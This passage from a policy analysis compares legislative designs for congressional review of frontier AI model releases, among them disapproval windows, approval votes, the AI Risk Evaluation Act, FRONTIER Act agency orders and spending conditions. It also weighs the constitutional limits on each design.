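A President who favored the release would have Commerce send the notice, then wait 30 days and veto any resolution. If Congress had also copied the emergency waiver, he could skip the wait by saying that defenders needed the model immediately. A President who favored release was the most likely case for most of 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in mid-September Trump still opposed regulation and Congress had no consensus. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that two weeks later Speaker Johnson pledged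 "steady hands" but no legislation. Democratic majorities could probably get a resolution through the House committee from January, but 34 senators could still sustain a veto.

The developer might make concessions anyway. An AI company can tighten a safeguard or hold back a feature in days, whereas Boeing couldn't have redesigned a radar plane in the last week of the AWACS review. The company would also rather not launch a product that 55 senators have just voted to block. This is the best reason to want a window when the President is on the developer's side. But about 19 flagship launches a year would each wait a month, most of them unopposed, to get concessions on one or two. That delay seems hard to justify for hosted models, which the government could restrict later if Congress gave it the power. It is easier to justify for published weights, because any concession has to come before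 the release.

Congress would have its best chance of stopping a release if the President didn't much care about it. If he neither signs nor vetoes a resolution while Congress is in session, it becomes law after the ten days, which is day 30 in the spring example. In a long recess it may die instead, though lawyers disagree about which recesses count. In that situation, a window would be most useful for something like a smaller company's open-weight model, which no federal agency had examined and which Congress would otherwise hear about from the news.

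But Presidents may rarely be indifferent. The Trump administration took a close interest in both companies' models in June, and the most powerful models are the most likely to get a President's attention. Congress could also block the wrong releases. A small developer has few allies in Washington, and its larger competitors have a strong incentive to tell members of Congress that its model is unsafe.

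A President who opposed the release would tell Commerce not to issue the license. Congress would get no notice, the 30 days would never start, and nobody would vote. The law would have given him the licensing power that the Center for American Progress accuses Trump of assuming without a statute. This is the most serious objection to copying the arms sale rules. The President's power to refuse an arms sale is old and mostly uncontroversial, but Congress would be creating the power to refuse an AI release in order to review how he used it.

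The law could avoid this problem by letting the developer notify Congress itself and launch after 30 days unless Congress disapproves. A President who wanted to stop the launch would then need a majority in each chamber. Because he could sign the resolution the day it arrived, Congress would in practice have until day 30 to pass it, instead of day 18. If the law also barred officials from blocking a launch in any other way, the window would protect developers from secret or vindictive decisions while leaving a way to stop a dangerous model.

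Officials could still ask for a delay. OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a company that wants federal contracts may prefer agreeing quietly to facing a public vote on whether its model is dangerous.

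## Alternative designs and their legal limits

A disapproval window favors a decision's supporters, because the decision takes effect if Congress does nothing and 34 senators can sustain a veto of a disapproval resolution. Congress could instead require its approval before a decision takes effect, or it could stop voting on individual decisions and rely on deadlines, money or an agency. The record on arms sales is only a partial guide to these designs, because an American AI company has constitutional rights that a foreign government buying weapons does not.

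### Requiring a vote of approval

An approval requirement lets a decision go ahead only if both chambers vote for it. In 1986, then-Senator Joe Biden proposed this for controversial arms sales, which his bill identified by price and buyer. Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced a much broader version, the National Security Powers Act, in 2021. According to a summary from Murphy's office, the President would need authorization from Congress for wars, certain arms sales and lasting national emergencies. Each authorization would expire automatically, and unauthorized activities would lose their funding after a set number of days.

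The bill's arms sale section, the *Arms Export Reform Act of 2021* (U.S. Congress, 2021), would require Congress to approve sales of air-to-ground munitions, armored vehicles, armed aircraft and security training worth at least $14 million, and of firearms worth at least $1 million. Israel, NATO members and other close allies would keep a disapproval window, extended from 15 days to 20. Sales to Israel, the subject of most recent Senate votes, would therefore still go ahead by default. The bill also appears to repeal the existing window for weapons that are not on its list, such as air defense radars, so Congress would have a stronger check but on fewer sales.

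The bill would also limit the emergency waiver. The President would have to justify each sale separately, the weapons would have to arrive within 60 days unless Congress allowed longer, and the waiver could not cover production abroad. That last limit would have excluded the 2019 agreement to make bomb parts in Saudi Arabia. The guided bombs that Secretary of State Marco Rubio released for Israel in February 2025 would have missed the 60-day deadline by years, since the official notice listed 2028 as the expected start of deliveries, according to Giroti.

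BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as referral to committee in July 2021. Members reintroduced its House counterpart, the *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act*, in the next Congress, but it did not become law either.

Giroti argues for approval votes in a Georgetown law journal. Officials who need 51 senators and 218 representatives would consult Congress early and adjust a sale to win votes, whereas now they can wait for opponents to fall short of a two-thirds majority. An approval also goes to the President for signature, so it raises no problem under *INS v. Chadha*.

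Critics reply that Congress doesn't have time to vote on every sale. A coalition of advocacy groups estimated that the Senate bill would require votes on about 60 cases a year, many of which Congress could combine. But combining them would weaken the review. In June 2019 the Senate dealt with 20 Gulf arms transfers in a single vote, so the public learned little about what any senator thought of a particular one.

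Giroti responds to the objection that a gridlocked Congress would block sales by accident. He argues that a simple majority is easier to assemble than two-thirds, and that Congress approved arms for Ukraine quickly. But today opponents need a two-thirds majority to stop a sale, while supporters need no votes. An approval requirement would therefore make sales easier to stop. Ukraine is also a favorable example, because so many members wanted to help. A sale of trainer aircraft to a country that few members think about would be a better test.

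Giroti also answers that a sale Congress can't agree on may be too controversial to make. This is reasonable if Congress votes the sale down, but it doesn't cover a sale that never gets a vote because the Senate is busy with a budget.

### Approving models one at a time

The inaction objection is stronger for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together release about 19 flagship models a year, and Congress has struggled to pass any AI legislation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, told Roll Call that month that he did not see an AI measure getting a vote.

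This record may exaggerate the problem. The FRONTIER Act is 74 pages long and has many provisions that someone could object to, whereas a fast track can force a vote on a one-sentence resolution. Leaders who want models released would also have a reason to schedule the votes. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", so he would presumably try to prevent an accidental one.

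The bigger danger may be that members would demand concessions in return for their votes. A senator whose vote could decide whether OpenAI launches a product next week could demand a data center, a change in what the model says about politics, or something unrelated to AI. OpenAI could afford to negotiate with 535 members of Congress, but a university laboratory or a startup with 30 employees could not, and might never get a vote on its release.

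Approval requirements would also work differently for models. The government decides whether to sell weapons, license a chip export or sign a nuclear agreement, so H.R. 5022 on chips and Senator Ed Markey's bill on Saudi Arabia would restrict official decisions. A company can currently release a model without anyone's permission. If Congress required its own approval first, every covered release would be banned unless Congress passed a statute allowing it.

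Such a ban is easiest to defend when it applies to published weights, which nobody can recall, and only where government tests have found a serious danger. A mistaken refusal would delay users, but the developer could still sell access to the model running on its own computers.

### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Its text does not support the occasional description of it as an approval system. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, for example, refers to "pre-market approvals".

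The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needed, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that had not complied could not release a covered model, either by selling access or by publishing its weights. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

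A developer that cooperates may release its model whatever the tests show. The bill sets no passing score and does not require the tests to be finished before release. The department would give the developer a report on the risks and could recommend ways to contain them, but would have no power to forbid the release. It might be able to delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, since the bill sets no limit on such requests and a developer that had not yet answered would be out of compliance.

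*Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory authority over developers and no new money. It still calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because developers would have to hand over information and could be fined, and expects it to grow into active regulation. The bill's text supports that expectation. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, and update it every year. It would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

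Hawley told Roll Call in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". The bill would make participation compulsory and cover dangers besides hacking, such as models that deceive their operators. Congress would receive the results at least once a year, but not advance notice of particular releases.

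The bill contains one approval requirement, for changes to the definition of a covered model. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Biometric Update points out that better training methods can make models much more capable without a matching increase in computing power, so some dangerous systems might fall below the threshold. If the department proposed a new definition to cover them, inaction would favor the developers, because any company that preferred the old definition would only have to keep one chamber from voting.

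The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. Its Under Secretary could change the computing threshold by regulation, but only to increase it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to take better training methods into account, although these are a reason to lower the threshold. The European Union has a better approach, which lets the Commission move its threshold in either direction unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. A disapproval window suits decisions like this, which come up once every year or two, apply to every company, and can wait a month with little harm.

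### Waiting without a vote

Congress could require notice and a waiting period but leave out the disapproval resolution, as the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act does for chips. To object, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law.

For models, this could be a small change to the FRONTIER Act that requires developers to publish their risk reports 30 days before a release instead of "before, or concurrently with" it. Outside researchers could then look for errors, reporters could ask questions, and members of Congress could hold a hearing. Developers would not need a license, so the President would not gain a new power to refuse one.

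Congress would lose the forced vote, which gave the State Department a reason to settle objections to arms sales privately. Without the threat of a vote, a developer could wait out the 30 days without settling any objections. Publicity may have more influence on an AI company than on a foreign defense ministry, since the company has customers and employees who read the news, but this is a guess.

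Members could also fix the existing veto window. The Lobby News lists a December 2025 bill to change the House's fast-track rules for arms sale resolutions, which now help only if the committee has already acted. The bill had no recorded votes. The same change in a law on AI releases would let representatives force a vote, as senators can.

### A hold written into law

An informal hold gives four committee leaders more influence than most members get from a floor vote, so Congress might want to put it in a statute. A law could, for example, bar the Commerce Department from licensing a release while the chair or senior minority member of a committee objects.

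*Chadha* almost certainly forbids letting a single member of Congress veto a release, since even a whole chamber can't change a company's legal position by itself. Congress has already tried to get around the rule by giving the power to a separate body. It transferred Washington's two main airports to a regional authority on the condition that a review board of nine members of Congress could veto the authority's major decisions. The Supreme Court struck down the board in 1991.

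A duty to answer questions is legally safer. The arms sale law already lets senior committee members request an extra notice 30 days before weapons ship. A law on AI models could require Commerce, or the developer, to answer written questions from the committees before a release. The law would have to set a fixed deadline, because making release depend on satisfying the questioner would bring back the veto.

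Congress can also bargain for a hold. In 1984 President Reagan announced that he would ignore provisions requiring NASA to get committee approval before exceeding certain spending limits. The House Appropriations Committee threatened to repeal both the approval clause and NASA's permission to exceed the limits. NASA's administrator then promised in a letter that the agency would not exceed them without the committees' approval. Such a promise has no legal force, but NASA had a practical reason to keep it. An AI company that raises its own money would have less reason to do so, because it needs much less from a committee than NASA does.

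### Permission that expires

Congress could let a model go on sale at once under a temporary license of, say, 90 days, and make renewal depend on what happened during that period. Officials would then have evidence from real use instead of predictions. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Biometric Update, warns that testing before release is "not enough" and wants the government to collect reports of harm as well. Renewal would give officials a deadline for acting on those reports.

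The weakness is that renewals tend to become automatic. American presidents have to renew national emergencies every year, yet Giroti counts 39 still in force, some from the 1970s. The National Security Powers Act would end new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Under a similar rule for AI models, Congress would face a deadline for every popular product, with hospitals and software companies pressing for an extension.

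A temporary license can't help with published weights, because people keep their copies after it expires. Renewal may also come too late for hosted models. Anthropic has been replacing its Opus model about every two months, so a 90-day license would often come up for renewal after most users had moved to the next version.

Expiration dates work better for restrictions. If the government suspends a model, the suspension could end after a fixed time unless Congress votes to continue it. If Congress did nothing, the model would return to the market. This protects developers from a vindictive President but makes it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

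### Conditions on spending

Congress has had more success with spending restrictions than with disapproval votes, partly because Presidents need spending bills. In 2016, Congress helped stop Pakistan's purchase of F-16s by refusing to let American aid pay for the planes.

Congress can't block a frontier AI release by cutting its funding, because developers pay for their own launches. It could forbid federal agencies to buy AI services from any company that releases a model without 30 days' notice. A company could still release without notice if it gave up its federal customers, which makes this rule less coercive than a license and easier to defend in court. The rule would have no effect on a Chinese laboratory or an American one that doesn't want federal contracts.

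The condition would also have to stay close to what the government is buying. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make private groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive federal money to fight AIDS. A condition on a model's safety tests is easier to justify than one on its opinions. Most spending conditions last only a year, so Congress would have to keep renewing this one.

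### An agency with a court behind it

Congress could write the standard and let an agency apply it, instead of deciding about each model itself. The most developed example is the emergency order process in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary of Commerce would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing. If the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A judge could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

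This is faster than Congress and gives the developer reasons it can dispute. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model, which addresses the case where a senator wins a vote against a model and its developer replaces it a week later. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

A provisional order can last 45 days, and courts may hear only constitutional claims against it until the Secretary issues a final order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, courts will never hear most objections. Commerce could therefore keep a model off the market for 15 days longer than a 30-day window would, without needing a vote in Congress or facing an ordinary lawsuit. The bill does bar the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

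The opposite problem is that the Secretary might not act. The bill would make the largest developers hire independent, government-licensed organizations to assess their safety at least twice a year. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" then issue an order but doesn't have to, and courts usually won't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, under the 1985 Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Chaney*. So if the President favors a release, this design is as weak as a veto window. Congress could improve it by requiring the Secretary to explain any refusal to the committees within a few days.

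The bill's sponsors have presented it as a targeted measure. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests and pressed for a committee session in September. Roll Call reports that a separate bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

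### Laws about one company's model

A resolution to block a particular release would name one company's product, so the developer would probably argue that it was a bill of attainder. The Constitution forbids such bills, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial.

An AI developer's best precedent for arguing that Congress is punishing it is a 2002 case about the utility Consolidated Edison. After an outage at one of the company's nuclear plants, New York passed a law that stopped it from charging customers for the extra costs. A federal appeals court struck the law down as punishment. A developer that had just suffered an embarrassing safety incident could make the same argument, especially if members of Congress had talked about teaching it a lesson.

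Congress would answer that a law can name its target without being a bill of attainder. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that took control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers, calling him "a legitimate class of one". A bill of attainder must also punish, and keeping a dangerous product off the market looks more like prevention. In December 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected TikTok's claim that a law forcing its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban was a bill of attainder.

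Congress probably has the better argument if the resolution gives safety reasons and lets the developer fix the problem and try again. A permanent ban on everything a company makes would be much riskier. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause protects corporations, though the court in Consolidated Edison held that it does.

A general rule, such as a ban on publishing the weights of any model that fails a certain test, would largely avoid the problem. But an agency or court would then have to decide which models the rule covered, and Congress would have little reason to vote on each release.

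### Whether a model is speech

Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech protected by the First Amendment, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. If model weights count as speech too, a law that makes developers wait for permission to publish them is a prior restraint, the kind of restriction courts distrust most. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unprotected. A veto window lets the legislature block a release without going to court or proving that the weights are unprotected.

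The developer could add that a model's answers are text, that the developer chose through training what kind of answers to encourage, and that users have a right to read them. This argument would be powerful if members of Congress had complained about a model's politics before voting to block its release.

The government's best answer is that people use weights, which are billions of numbers, to make a machine do something, and nobody reads them for their ideas. In a 2001 case about a program for copying DVDs, a federal appeals court accepted that the code was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. The Supreme Court also upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, on national security grounds unrelated to the content of the videos. Congress would be in a similar position if it blocked a model because it helps people make nerve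 gas, though a court would still ask whether a narrower measure could have worked.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's weights or outputs are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. That decision does not bind other courts.

This uncertainty matters most for published weights, where a review before release would be most useful. Putting weights online for anyone to study looks more like publishing than selling access to a hosted service does. A law that covered both should let courts strike down the rules for one and keep the rules for the other.

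### Property and a fair hearing

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A developer that had spent billions of dollars on a model could argue that a permanent block on release destroyed most of the model's value. The government would reply that the company still owned the model, could use it internally and could release a safer version. A 30-day delay is a weak basis for a claim, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts have not decided how these rules apply to a model that its owner may keep but not sell.

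Trade secrets are a more practical concern. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government may require a company to disclose them before it can sell a product, but it may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it promised to protect. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department collect a company's model weights and training data, but has no specific rules for protecting trade secrets. Congress should add some, if only because a leak would help competitors and foreign governments.

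Due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property, usually requires a hearing when officials decide one person's case, but not when a legislature passes a general law. A resolution against one model falls between the two. Justice Lewis Powell raised this concern in *Chadha*, where the House had passed judgment on six named people. Congress's best argument is that a joint resolution is a full statute, signed by the President or passed over a veto by two-thirds of each house. The developer would argue that members had decided a factual dispute about its product without hearing its evidence. No court appears to have settled this question for a disapproval resolution. Inviting the developer to testify would take Congress an afternoon and make its position much stronger.

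The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend on this point because it provides hearings. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately, partly because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards.

### The designs compared

| Design | Stopping | Changing terms | Delay | Information | Members on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requirement | Yes, unless both chambers vote for the release | Strong, since the developer needs votes | Until Congress acts | Whatever it takes to win votes | Yes, if a vote takes place |
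| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate | Advice only | Until the developer hands over what officials request | Test results for officials; a yearly plan for Congress | Only on a new definition |
| Notice and waiting, no vote | Only by ordinary law | Through publicity | Fixed | Strong if the notice is public | No |
| Hold with legal force | Almost certainly unconstitutional | None once a court strikes it down | The same | The same | The same |
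| Duty to answer committee questions | No | Some | Fixed | Strong | No |
| Temporary license | At renewal, for hosted models | At each renewal | Little at first | Evidence from real use | Only if Congress votes on renewals |
| Spending condition | No, but a company can lose federal business | Strong if it wants that business | As the condition requires | As the condition requires | On the whole spending bill |
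| Agency orders with court review | Yes, if the Secretary acts | Strong, since fixing the risk can lift the order | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Written reasons; notice to Congress within three days | No |
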